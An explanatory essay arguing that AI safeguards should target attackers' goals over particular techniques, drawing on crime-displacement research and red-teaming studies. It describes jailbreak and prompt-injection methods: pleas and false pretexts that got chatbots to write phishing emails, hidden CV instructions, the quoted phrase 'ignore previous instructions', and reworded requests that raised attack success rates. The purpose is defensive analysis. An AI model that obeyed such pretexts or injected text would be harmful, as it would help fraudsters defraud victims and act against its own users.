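# Designing AI safeguards around attackers' goals rather than their techniques

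## The argument for targeting goals, and the terms it uses

An AI safeguard is any measure that a developer or deployer takes to stop an AI system from helping with harm, such as fraud, hacking or weapons-making. (A deployer is a company or agency that builds a service on a model, often someone else's.) Attackers look for ways round safeguards, and developers often respond by closing each one as they learn of it. The alternative is to start from attackers' goals and act on whatever they need to achieve them, whichever method they use. The case for this approach rests on a few claims about attackers and defences, all open to dispute.

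Phishing emails trick people into handing over money or personal information. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to write some and is refused can reword the request. Reporters did this for Reuters' special report *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025. They asked ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's model GPT-5, for emails that would lure elderly people into giving to a fake charity. ChatGPT declined and described the request as a scam. When they added a polite plea for help, ChatGPT wrote three fundraising emails for a fictional non-profit, with places to insert links.

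### Goals, techniques and jailbreaks

An attacker goal is the outcome that a person misusing a system wants. The fraudster in this case wants money, while other attackers might want stolen data or working instructions for a weapon. A technique is a particular way of getting past a defence to reach that outcome. The polite plea was a weak technique. Heiding and Lermen (2025) tried several others in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, the study behind the Reuters report. In some prompts they posed as university researchers, and in others they told the model that its safety filters were off. In a third set they left out any criminal purpose and asked for, say, a message from a grandchild in distress who needs money quickly. The wording varies a good deal between prompts, but the email that the fraudster hopes to receive hardly changes.

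MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, makes the same distinction in different terms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses "hazard" for the harmful outcome and "attack" for the mechanism someone uses to try to cause it. It treats the two as independent dimensions, so a tester can use one attack across every hazard or test a single hazard with many attacks.

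*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, uses "attacker goal" more narrowly, to mean only the harmful request that the attacker smuggles in. For weapon instructions, the narrow and wider senses are nearly the same, because the text is most of what the asker wants from the system. They differ for fraud, because a fraudster wants a phishing email only as a way to get someone's savings, and may try a phone script instead if they can't get the email. The argument below uses the wider sense.

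A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Some jailbreaks work only once, for one request, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, as opposed to a single toxic remark. The threshold for "most" is a convention. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal when its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it works, is above 75% in at least one of the domains they test. Reusability matters little to a fraudster who needs a single email, but it saves a fraudster running a whole campaign, with a fake website, text messages and answers to suspicious victims,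 from having to start again at every refusal.

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI system will read, so that the system acts against its own user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate puts hidden text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. A fraudster could use the same weakness on an assistant that reads a victim's email and can make payments. The fraudster's goal would still be money, even though they would never have asked a chatbot to write anything.

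### Where safeguards sit

Chatbots typically apply several safeguards to each request. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the sequence to Reuters. Filters check the prompt before it reaches the model. The model then answers or refuses, according to its training. More filters check the answer before the user sees it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two uses of training in its 2025 report on mitigations. Developers can try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model, for example by removing certain material from its training texts, or they can leave the ability in place and train the model to refuse. ChatGPT's first answer to the reporters was a refusal of the second kind, since the model was already able to write the email.

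Permissions determine who may use an AI system, which of its abilities each user gets, and what the system itself may do. For example, they determine which files it can open, whether it can send a message or only draft one, and whether a person has to approve a payment. Permissions matter most for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email and web browsers.

Account monitoring covers a longer stretch of activity than any filter on a single message. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including scams, that the company's threat intelligence team found and disrupted over about eight months. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a fraud operation in Cambodia and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Such monitoring needs records, which some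 business customers do not let a developer keep. Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) reports on a tool for these customers, in public beta since November 2026. It flags misuse of Anthropic's model Claude that is spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

Developers increasingly combine these layers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defence in depth. Users mostly notice the layers when one of them acts. For example, US Government Accountability Office investigators who posed as attackers for *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) had requests denied, information removed and accounts suspended.

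### Blocking the trick or blocking what it is for

Safeguards in the same place can respond to different things. A technique-based safeguard blocks a known technique or family of techniques. The simplest example is a list of forbidden phrases. David C advises against relying on a filter that looks for "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can phrase the same thing in endless other ways. A detector trained on past jailbreaks is also technique-based, but more flexible than a list. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a different defence, says the main limitation of such detectors is their coverage, since they may do well on attacks like the ones in their training data but lag behind new ones.

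Safeguards of this type can also reject harmless prompts. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer may train a system to recognise the signs of a jailbreak and reject any prompt that shows them, whatever its content. Such a system refuses a novelist who sets up an elaborate role-play for innocent reasons, because it treats the role-play as a sign of a jailbreak.

A goal-based safeguard acts on something that every route to the goal shares, whichever technique the attacker uses. Either type can sit in any of the places described above, as the phishing case shows:

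| Where it sits | Technique-based version | Goal-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to refuse prompts that use a known role-play | Keep the dangerous ability out of the model |
| Filters | Block prompts that contain a known jailbreak phrase | Block scam messages, however the user asked for them |
| Permissions | Bar an email assistant from one website that a past injection used | Bar the assistant from making payments while it handles strangers' mail |
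| Account monitoring | Flag accounts that paste in known jailbreaks | Flag accounts that turn out appeals for dozens of charities that do not exist |

Goal-based safeguards come in four main kinds. A **content filter** checks the substance of the user's request or the model's output. For example, the developers of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) system write down categories of harmful and permissible content, generate training data from them, and train one filter for inputs and another for outputs. An output filter can check the finished email regardless of whether the fraudster begged, lied or posed as a researcher to get it.

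A **capability limit** removes a dangerous ability from a model or withholds it from most users. It works poorly against phishing, because writing a persuasive scam takes more or less the same ability as writing a persuasive email. It is better suited to rare specialist knowledge, which few honest users ask for.

**Permission limits** restrict what a system can do even after an attacker has taken control of it. David C relays the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have no more power over the user's bank account than the stranger has. Hidden instructions in the email might still fool the assistant, but the fraudster would get nothing from the account.

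**Account-level monitoring** looks for patterns across many requests. A long run of fundraising appeals under different names, mixed with fake bank alerts and tax demands, is much stronger evidence of fraud than a single appeal.

The two types are less distinct in practice than in their definitions. A filter that catches every kind of role-play is much broader than one that catches a single script, but it is still technique-based, because the fraudster can commit the same fraud without role-play. A useful test is whether an attacker could avoid what the safeguard looks for and still reach the goal. If so, the safeguard is technique-based. Some safeguards that are goal-based in design may become technique-based once built. If developers train a content filter mostly on known jailbreaks, for example, it may learn to detect features of those jailbreaks as well as the harmful content, or instead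 of it.

### Why nobody can block a goal directly

"Goal-based" is a slightly misleading name, because an AI system has no access to a person's goals. It has only text, files, tool calls and some account details. The emails that ChatGPT wrote for the reporters could have come from a real charity. They would have been fraudulent because of where the links led and who collected the money, and neither was in the text. Heiding and Lermen make the general point about phishing detectors that a malicious message and a legitimate one can be identical in form, so the content alone usually does not reveal the intention.

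A defender can block the things a person needs to reach their goal. A fraudster needs believable messages in quantity, a way to deliver them, somewhere for victims to enter their details, and an account to receive the money. An AI developer controls at most the first of these. Banks, email providers and the companies that register web addresses control the rest, and they may well be best placed to act against some goals.

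Blocking the output an attacker needs works better when that output is closely tied to the harm. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent have few innocent uses, so blocking the text comes close to blocking the goal. A warm email to pensioners has many innocent uses, so blocking it would also affect many legitimate users.

### The six premises

The argument for goal-based safeguards, in its full form, has six premises:

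1. The attacker's goal survives when a defender blocks one method.
2. Another method is cheap to find.
3. So a patch, a fix for one known method, raises the attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest method.
4. All routes to the goal share something that a defender can block.
5. Blocking it costs legitimate users little.
6. The attacker cannot get the same thing elsewhere.

The conclusion is that defenders should put their effort first into what the routes share.

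Suppose a fraudster knows three ways to get phishing emails out of a chatbot, which take ten minutes, twelve minutes and an hour. If the developer patches the ten-minute method, the fraudster switches to the next one and spends two more minutes. If the developer instead adds an hour's work to something all three methods need, the fastest method takes seventy minutes. But if another company's chatbot will write the same emails in fifteen minutes, the fraudster will use that one, and the obstacle adds only five minutes. In symbols, if an attacker's fastest method takes time *c*, a shared obstacle adds *s*, and an outside alternative takes *e*, the attacker spends the smaller of *c* + *s* and *e*.

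The first three premises make up the case against relying on patches, and they could be false. Many people who meet a refusal may give up. Criminologists have long studied how often offenders shift to another target or method after prevention, which they call displacement, and it need not happen every time. The effort the next method requires matters as much. If the fraudster's second method had taken ten hours, patching the first would have been well worth doing.

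The remaining premises, which make the positive case, need careful wording. A shared step is a step or resource that every *known* route to a goal needs. An attacker may still invent a route that avoids it, in which case the safeguard was technique-based, only broader than most. How much a safeguard hinders legitimate users depends heavily on the goal. In the example of the pensioners' email, a filter strict enough to stop every fake appeal would also stop many real ones. Attackers may also be able to get the same help elsewhere, and Timm and colleagues warn that malicious actors stopped by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for a more permissive model. A fraudster could also download an open-weight model, whose developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it, or write the emails by hand.

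The argument concludes that developers should prioritize safeguards that target attackers' goals over patches for particular techniques. It still leaves room for patches, which are often quick to make and may be all that a developer can do in the week after someone publishes a new jailbreak. The conclusion may also differ by domain, because the premises can hold for weapon instructions and fail for phishing.

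## How fixed are goals? Evidence from crime prevention

The argument for goal-based safeguards assumes that attackers keep their goal when a defender blocks one method. This is hard for AI developers to check, because they can see that a model refused a request but seldom learn what the person did next. Criminologists have studied the question among burglars, thieves and hijackers since the 1970s, and they have found that offenders switch to another method, place or target less often than most people expect. The exceptions are important because they include organised fraud and terrorism.

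### Two views of a blocked offender

Criminologists use the term "hydraulic view" for the idea that people offend because of their character or circumstances, so a new lock only moves crime elsewhere, like water in a pipe. If this were right, the first premise would hold for everybody. Situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding through measures such as locks, lighting and cameras, would also have little point. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, notes that hardly anyone defends the hydraulic view in print. It was mostly set out by supporters of situational prevention so that they could answer it. However, some police and security practitioners do appeal to it when they argue against measures that cover a single place.

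On the rival view, rational choice, an offender weighs up whether a crime is worth committing, often hastily and with poor information. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, write this as an inequality. A crime is more likely when

*p* × benefits > (1 − *p*) × costs

where *p* is the offender's own estimate of the chance of success. Take a thief who values the loot exactly as much as they fear arrest. If they put their chances at 60%, the left side is larger and they go ahead. A better lock that cuts the estimate to 30% reverses the inequality. The thief can then do the same sum for other crimes, and will switch only if one of them passes.

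The criminologist Nick Tilley supports this view with a thought experiment. If everyone removed their locks and switched off their alarms, crime would surely go up. So the locks and alarms must be preventing some crime now, not just moving it elsewhere.

In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) use rational choice theory to work out when offenders can substitute one crime for another. Their central concept is "choice-structuring properties", the features that make a type of crime attractive or feasible for a given person. For thefts of money, these include the likely takings, the skill, equipment and time required, the risk of arrest, and whether the thief has to face a victim. Offences substitute for one another only if they offer similar rewards and demand similar skills. Shoplifting and armed robbery both bring in money, but a shoplifter whose local supermarket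 improves its security is unlikely to take up armed robbery.

This complicates the first premise. Someone can still want money, and in that sense keep the goal, but decide that none of the remaining methods is worth the effort. If nobody pursues a goal, a defender is about as well off as if nobody had it.

### What offenders can change

*Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five types of displacement. Offenders may change the time of their crimes (temporal displacement), the place (spatial), the target, the method (tactical) or the type of offence. Tactical displacement fits the first premise most closely, since the offender keeps the same goal and changes only the method. A fraudster who rewords a refused prompt is doing this. In these terms, a fraudster who tries another company's chatbot has changed target, and one who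 stops phishing and sells fake concert tickets has changed offence.

Displacement can leave the public better off. If a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 in another, there are still 50 fewer overall. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crimes are fewer or less serious, and malign when offenders move on to something worse.

A measure sometimes also reduces crime in places, at times or against targets it never covered, an effect known as diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd suggest two reasons in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. Offenders may not know how far the new risk extends, so they avoid a wider area than they need to. They may also overestimate how much less rewarding the crime has become. A developer that publicises its account bans might get a similar effect from fraudsters who overestimate how closely it watches them, although this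 is a guess.

### How often displacement happens

Guerette and Bowers (2009) went through more than 200 evaluations of situational measures and found 102 that offered some evidence on displacement or diffusion. Many of these looked for it in several ways, which made 574 checks in all. The reviewers found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and signs of diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives a breakdown, which covers 572 checks:

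| What the offender changes | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

These are percentages of checks that found any displacement, not of offenders who switched or crimes that moved. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the crimes that moved with the crimes prevented. In those, spatial displacement cancelled only part of the gain when it happened. Later reviews covered police operations in small areas as well as situational measures. They pooled effect sizes instead of counting results, and found that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement.

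The figure for changes of method is the most relevant one here, but it is weak evidence. Researchers looked for such a change 49 times and saw it 11 times. Even if those 49 checks were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 36%. They were not a random sample, and Guerette and Bowers thought most of the evaluations behind them had designs too poor for a reliable estimate. Throughout the data, the reviewers also recorded only whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*.

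Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) studied a scheme that put gates across the alleys behind houses. Burglars eventually began to get in through the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. Some burglars evidently kept the same goal and changed technique, but not enough to undo the benefit of the gates.

Barnes gives several reasons to suspect that published studies undercount displacement. Successful projects are more likely to be evaluated, and favourable evaluations are more likely to be published. Many projects cover places with so little crime that a few displaced offences can't be distinguished from normal variation. Most studies also check for only one or two types of displacement, so they may miss others. Barnes cites Barr and Pease's (1990) conclusion that research has never ruled out total displacement and cannot do so. That seems logically right,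 but it is not evidence that total displacement is common. If it were, we would expect far more than a quarter of the checks to have found some sign of displacement.

Interviews with offenders bear more directly on the first premise, because they show what individuals do. In a study by Bennett and Wright (1984), 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Barnes points out that the researchers counted a burglar as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. A burglar who waited until the weekend would have counted as deterred, so the 43% could be well below the share who eventually tried again. On the other hand, the figure may overstate how persistent burglars are in general, since interviews of this kind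 tend to reach older and more experienced offenders, who may be more persistent than most.

Other interviews help explain why people stop. After street closures and intensive policing at a street prostitution market in London, researchers learned that many of the women did the work only because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up when it became harder and riskier. In a 2006 study by Weisburd and colleagues, people involved in drug dealing and prostitution said they would not move to certain areas because other offenders controlled those areas.

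### Measuring crime that moves

To say how much crime moved, researchers need to know what would have happened anyway. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced a measure called the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ. It uses three areas: a target area that gets the new measure, a buffer zone where displaced offenders might go, and a control area that the measure should not affect. Researchers count the crimes in each area before and after. If *T*, *B* and *C* are the counts in the target, buffer and control areas, then

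WDQ = (*B* after / *C* after − *B* before / *C* before) ÷ (*T* after / *C* after − *T* before / *C* before)

Dividing each count by the control area's count removes the general trend in crime. Suppose a town puts up alley gates and counts burglaries for a year before and a year after:

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | 40 |
| Buffer | 50 | 50 |
| Control | 500 | 400 |

The ratio of the target area to the control area falls from 0.20 to 0.10, a change of −0.10. The buffer zone's ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.125, a change of +0.025. The WDQ is 0.025 ÷ −0.10, or −0.25. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a positive quotient means diffusion, one between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 means displacement cancelled all of it. This town's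 quotient of −0.25 means displacement cancelled a quarter of the gain.

The buffer zone had ten more burglaries than expected. Its number of burglaries did not change, but burglary fell by a fifth in the control area, and the same fall would have left 40 in the buffer zone. The target area had 40 fewer burglaries than the 80 expected, so overall the gates prevented 30. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* calls this figure the total net effect.

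The sum relies on crimes counted in the buffer zone, so it misses a burglar who drives to a distant town or starts selling counterfeit goods online. Researchers can draw a bigger zone, but then a few dozen displaced burglaries are hard to detect among thousands of others. Slow displacement is also easy to miss, because most evaluations compare one period before the measure with one period after it. If the study of alley gates had stopped after the first few months, it might have found no change of method.

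AI developers also have difficulty measuring displacement. A developer that judges a patch by how often people still use the blocked jailbreak is like a police force that counts crimes only in the area it targeted. The developer would also need to count uses of other jailbreaks, misuse of other companies' models, and frauds that involve no AI, and it can see few of these.

### Three cases in which the goal persisted

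Averages across many small schemes can hide cases where offenders did adapt, such as British card fraud. Between 2003 and 2006, banks replaced cards that relied on a magnetic stripe and signature with chip-and-PIN cards. The chip made a card hard to copy, and the PIN made a stolen card hard to use in a shop. Neither helped with purchases by phone or online, where the buyer gives only the card's details.

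The card industry's annual figures show that fraud moved to purchases where the chip was not checked. Losses from lost and stolen cards fell from £114 million in 2004 to £54 million in 2008, while losses from phone, internet and mail-order purchases rose from £151 million to £328 million. Losses abroad rose from £93 million to £230 million because fraudsters kept copying magnetic stripes and used the copies in countries whose shops did not yet check the chip. Total card fraud fell from £505 million in 2004 to £427 million in 2006, then rose to £610 million in 2008.

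Some of that rise would have happened without the chip, because online shopping was growing quickly. The total then fell to £365 million by 2010, as banks and retailers added checks to online payments and more countries adopted chips. The fraudsters kept the same goal, but they needed a couple of years to make up what they had lost, and they did less well once the alternatives became harder too.

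Aircraft hijacking is a more troubling case. At the start of 1973, US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors and searching their hand luggage. The economist William Landes, whose work Dugan and colleagues summarise, estimated that without these checks there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied how security measures against one kind of attack affected other kinds. They analyzed quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 with a statistical model that allowed a change in one type of attack to affect the others. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) increased. When governments fortified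 embassies, barricade missions fell and assassinations increased. In the NSF's *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*, Sandler said terrorists "just substituted places and people who were less protected". He concluded that attacks on people killed more people than attacks on facilities, so this was malign displacement.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) pooled the results of five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports that security measures led to about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The effect on all attacks together was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of total displacement than it appears, because a moderate gain or loss could still produce a non-significant result, and the total counts a hijacking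 and an assassination equally. The studies also cover many of the same years, so they are not five independent tests.

Dugan and colleagues separated hijackers by motive, using especially complete records of 828 hijackings before 1986. They found that the security policies significantly reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims, but not those by terrorists. This doesn't fit well with Enders and Sandler's finding that terrorists switched away from hijacking, perhaps because the two teams used different data and definitions. On either account, few terrorists seem to have given up, and the rest either kept hijacking planes or found something else to attack.

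Another measure targeted the hijackers' goal. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many hijackers just wanted to get to Cuba. Once Cuba made hijacking a crime, fewer of them tried to divert planes there. How a hijacker got a weapon past the gate mattered less, because he might be imprisoned when he landed.

Car immobilisers show how long a block on one method can last. An immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless it detects a coded chip in the key, so hot-wiring no longer works. The European Union required them in all new cars from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016) estimated in *The Engine Immobiliser* that the devices cut car theft in the Netherlands by about 40% on average between 1995 and 2008, after accounting for thieves who turned to older cars without them.

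Thieves eventually found electronic ways round the immobiliser, helped by the spread of keyless entry. In England and Wales, police recorded more than 500,000 vehicle thefts a year in the early 1990s and only about 75,000 in 2013–14. By 2022–23 the number had risen to about 130,000. The Home Office said in 2025 that electronic devices were involved in 40% of vehicle thefts. Some people had clearly still wanted to steal cars, but the immobiliser had prevented many thefts in the meantime. It worked by blocking a technique, since a thief who had the key, or could imitate it, could still drive away. A technique-based safeguard can therefore be very valuable if the next technique is hard enough to develop.

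### Three kinds of attacker

The averages and the exceptions are easier to reconcile when we consider who the offenders were. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with other targets and methods, and what opportunities are within their reach. The guide's categories of motivation suggest a rough division of attackers into three kinds.

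**Opportunists** offend because it is easy. The guide's examples include the casual shoplifter who will not travel to a distant supermarket, and the hotel guest who takes an alarm clock but would never seek out a hotel where the clocks aren't fastened down. For these people the first premise is mostly false. Their AI counterpart is someone who asks a chatbot for a nasty message about a colleague and gives up when it refuses. A patch that removes the easiest jailbreak may be enough to stop them.

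**Profit-seekers** want money and do not much care how they get it. When blocked, they look for other targets and crimes that pay about as well, as the card fraudsters did. They persist as long as some route is profitable, so a defender can stop them by making every route unprofitable, even if some remain possible. They also need somewhere to collect the money, and researchers have found that even spammers depend on a small number of banks.

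**Committed** attackers want a particular outcome so badly that the usual effort and risk hardly deter them. Some terrorists are in this group, and state hackers ordered to break into a particular network might be too. The first premise is most plausible for this group. They will put up with delay, learn new skills and accept a worse method if the better one is blocked.

The same person may belong to different groups on different days, and a developer can rarely tell which group from one request. The mix of attackers matters more than the average rate of displacement. A shop that deters three thieves in four has done well, but a developer that deters three would-be poisoners in four still has to worry about the fourth, who may be the most capable. Assuming that every blocked user will come back by another route is therefore a mistake for ordinary misuse, but a sensible working assumption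 for the gravest kinds, even if most of the people who ask are only curious.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Much of the evidence that offenders give up comes from physical crime, where switching targets is inconvenient. Burglars prefer streets they know, and criminologists expect less displacement farther from the places an offender visits in daily life. Distance and rival gangs' territory don't constrain someone online, who may be able to switch to another company's model by opening a browser tab.

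Skills can also spread faster among AI attackers than among other offenders. Most offenders learn slowly, from their associates and from practice, and a method can even die out. Barnes gives the example of bank burglary, which security technology made so difficult that younger criminals no longer knew anyone who had tried it. A jailbreak, however, is often just text. Once one skilled person has published it, thousands of people who could never have devised it can paste it into a chatbot, so even an opportunist can use an attack that took a committed attacker's persistence to develop.

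Attackers copied each other in the physical world too, but more slowly. Dugan and colleagues describe work by Holden (1986) on US hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for extortion prompted two further attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days, while failed hijackings prompted none. The imitators learned of the method from the news, and each still had to board a plane and risk being shot.

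The biggest difference may be that AI users lose so little when an attempt fails. A burglar who tries a locked door might wake the household, but a failed prompt usually wastes only a few seconds. The right-hand side of the inequality that Dugan and colleagues use is then close to zero, so even a small chance of success makes another attempt worthwhile. This suggests that AI users will change technique more readily than burglars do, and that the 22% figure for changes of method is more likely to be too low than too high for jailbreaks.

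Chatbot developers have one advantage over householders, which is that they can record each failed attempt and close the account after enough of them. A burglar who tries a door and walks away usually leaves no trace. Closing accounts adds some risk to failed attempts, at least until the attacker opens a new account.

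## How easily attackers on AI systems change technique

The case against patching individual attack techniques depends on attackers being able to find another method easily after a refusal. In one case Google described, an attacker asked its model Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that the attacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini helped. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, the attacker had links to China and later used the same story to get advice on phishing and other tasks.

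Other attackers seem to give up. Computer Weekly reported that a hacking group asked Gemini for code to overwhelm websites with traffic, was refused, and abandoned the session. Cases like these can't show how often a second method works, so researchers themselves attack the defences to find out.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defence and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or adjusts the attacks for that particular defence. Most people who proposed defences for language models had relied on static tests, or on automated attacks that took no account of how the defence worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences adaptively.

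The attacks all repeated the same loop of proposing text, scoring the result and revising the best attempts, but they used four different methods. Gradient attacks use the target model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it for those that come closer to succeeding. In search attacks, a language model writes variations on the most promising attempts so far. The fourth method used human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

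The defences also fell into four groups. Some added instructions or markers to the prompt, and some trained the model on examples of attacks. Others put a separate filter beside the model, or ran a check that was meant to be hidden from the attacker. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

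The table shows part of the results, for search attacks on agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents did simulated office tasks, and the attacks were prompt injections. The last column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding cases where the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Type | Success of one fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts |
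|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Nasr and colleagues looked through the search program's successful attacks and noticed no completely new strategy. The program had tried known tricks in different forms until one worked, which is close to what the second premise predicts.

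Some combinations held up better. When the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. The researchers believe a larger budget would have closed the gap, but they did not test this. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but agents protected by it completed only 39% of their legitimate tasks, compared with 74% for agents with no defence.

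Nasr and colleagues did not test designs in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that try to recognise or resist attacks, but not against designs like these, which limit what the agent is permitted to do.

### What a list of old attacks measures

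A filter that blocked only exact copies of the 300 attacks in a public test set would get a perfect score on that test, even though an attacker could get past it by changing a single word. Real defences generalise better than this, but developers can't learn how much better from a static test, because it only checks whether a defence blocks particular techniques, not whether an attacker could still reach the goal with others.

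Models can also learn to resist the old attacks, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the fixed attack worked 0.3% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Even a filter that did nothing would seem to stop nearly all of these attacks on that model.

A company that tests defences only with fixed prompts may choose the one that is easier to beat with repeated attempts. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) compared two defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. One reminded the model of its safety obligations, and the other marked the user's message as data. Fixed prompts succeeded 8% of the time against the first and 7% against the second, a difference that could easily be chance. When the attacker had ten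 attempts at each request, the rates were 16% and 31%.

Wording is another weakness of these tests. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, test whether a model refuses. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that the requests are full of phrases few real criminals would type, such as "without getting caught". Many requests are also near-copies of others, including more than 45% of those in AdvBench by one measure of similarity.

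Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the requests without the alarming phrases while keeping their purpose and details. Across the models they tested, the average attack success rate rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. When they let the rewriting model learn from its failures and try again, it succeeded at least 90% of the time against every model, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

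These figures may be somewhat too high. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful and practical, and some of the rewritten requests were set in an invented world, so an attacker would have to translate the answer back to the real one. But a lenient judge alone can't explain such a large rise. The models had apparently learned to refuse requests that sound criminal. To the extent that refusal training depends on alarming words, it guards against particular techniques, even though it is designed around attackers' goals.

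### Did the attackers just have more money?

One objection is that researchers at the leading AI companies can run attacks that a criminal can't. Nasr and colleagues say they assumed an attacker with large computing resources and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their reinforcement learning attacks used a private model with no safety training, which few outsiders would have. For prompt injection, they also gave the search program information that real attackers often lack, such as a filter's score for how likely a message was to be malicious.

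Their own results counter much of the objection, however. The median number of attempts per search ranged from 13 to 46 in the table, and from 13 to 110 across all the models and defences in that part of the study. The program that wrote the attempts ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use. Spotlighting raised the median only from 13 attempts to 14, which is barely an obstacle for an attacker on any budget.

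Bayoumi and colleagues used far fewer resources. They ran their attacks on a single consumer graphics card, using a small open-weight model as the attacker and limiting it to ten attempts. Each harmful request took about four minutes. On Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, the attack success rate against their strongest defence still rose from 10% to 45%.

Another experiment tested whether the attacker was learning from the model's replies or just making more attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that saw the replies beat the strongest defence on 48, and one that learned only that each attempt had failed beat it on 41, so most of the gain came from trying again. Repeated attempts still helped less than they would have if each had an independent 10% chance of success. Ten such attempts would succeed about 65% of the time, but the actual figure was 45%, which suggests that some requests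 were much harder than others.

Newer and larger models resist attacks better. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 ICML paper, Jain, Hartmann and Li set AI attackers against models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 21 scenarios. The attackers' success rate was 0–1% on the first attempt and 8–19% after 15 rounds. These rates are far below those in the twelve-defence study, although the tasks were different. The defending models also treated each message as new, so they could not notice repeated attempts, which account monitoring might detect.

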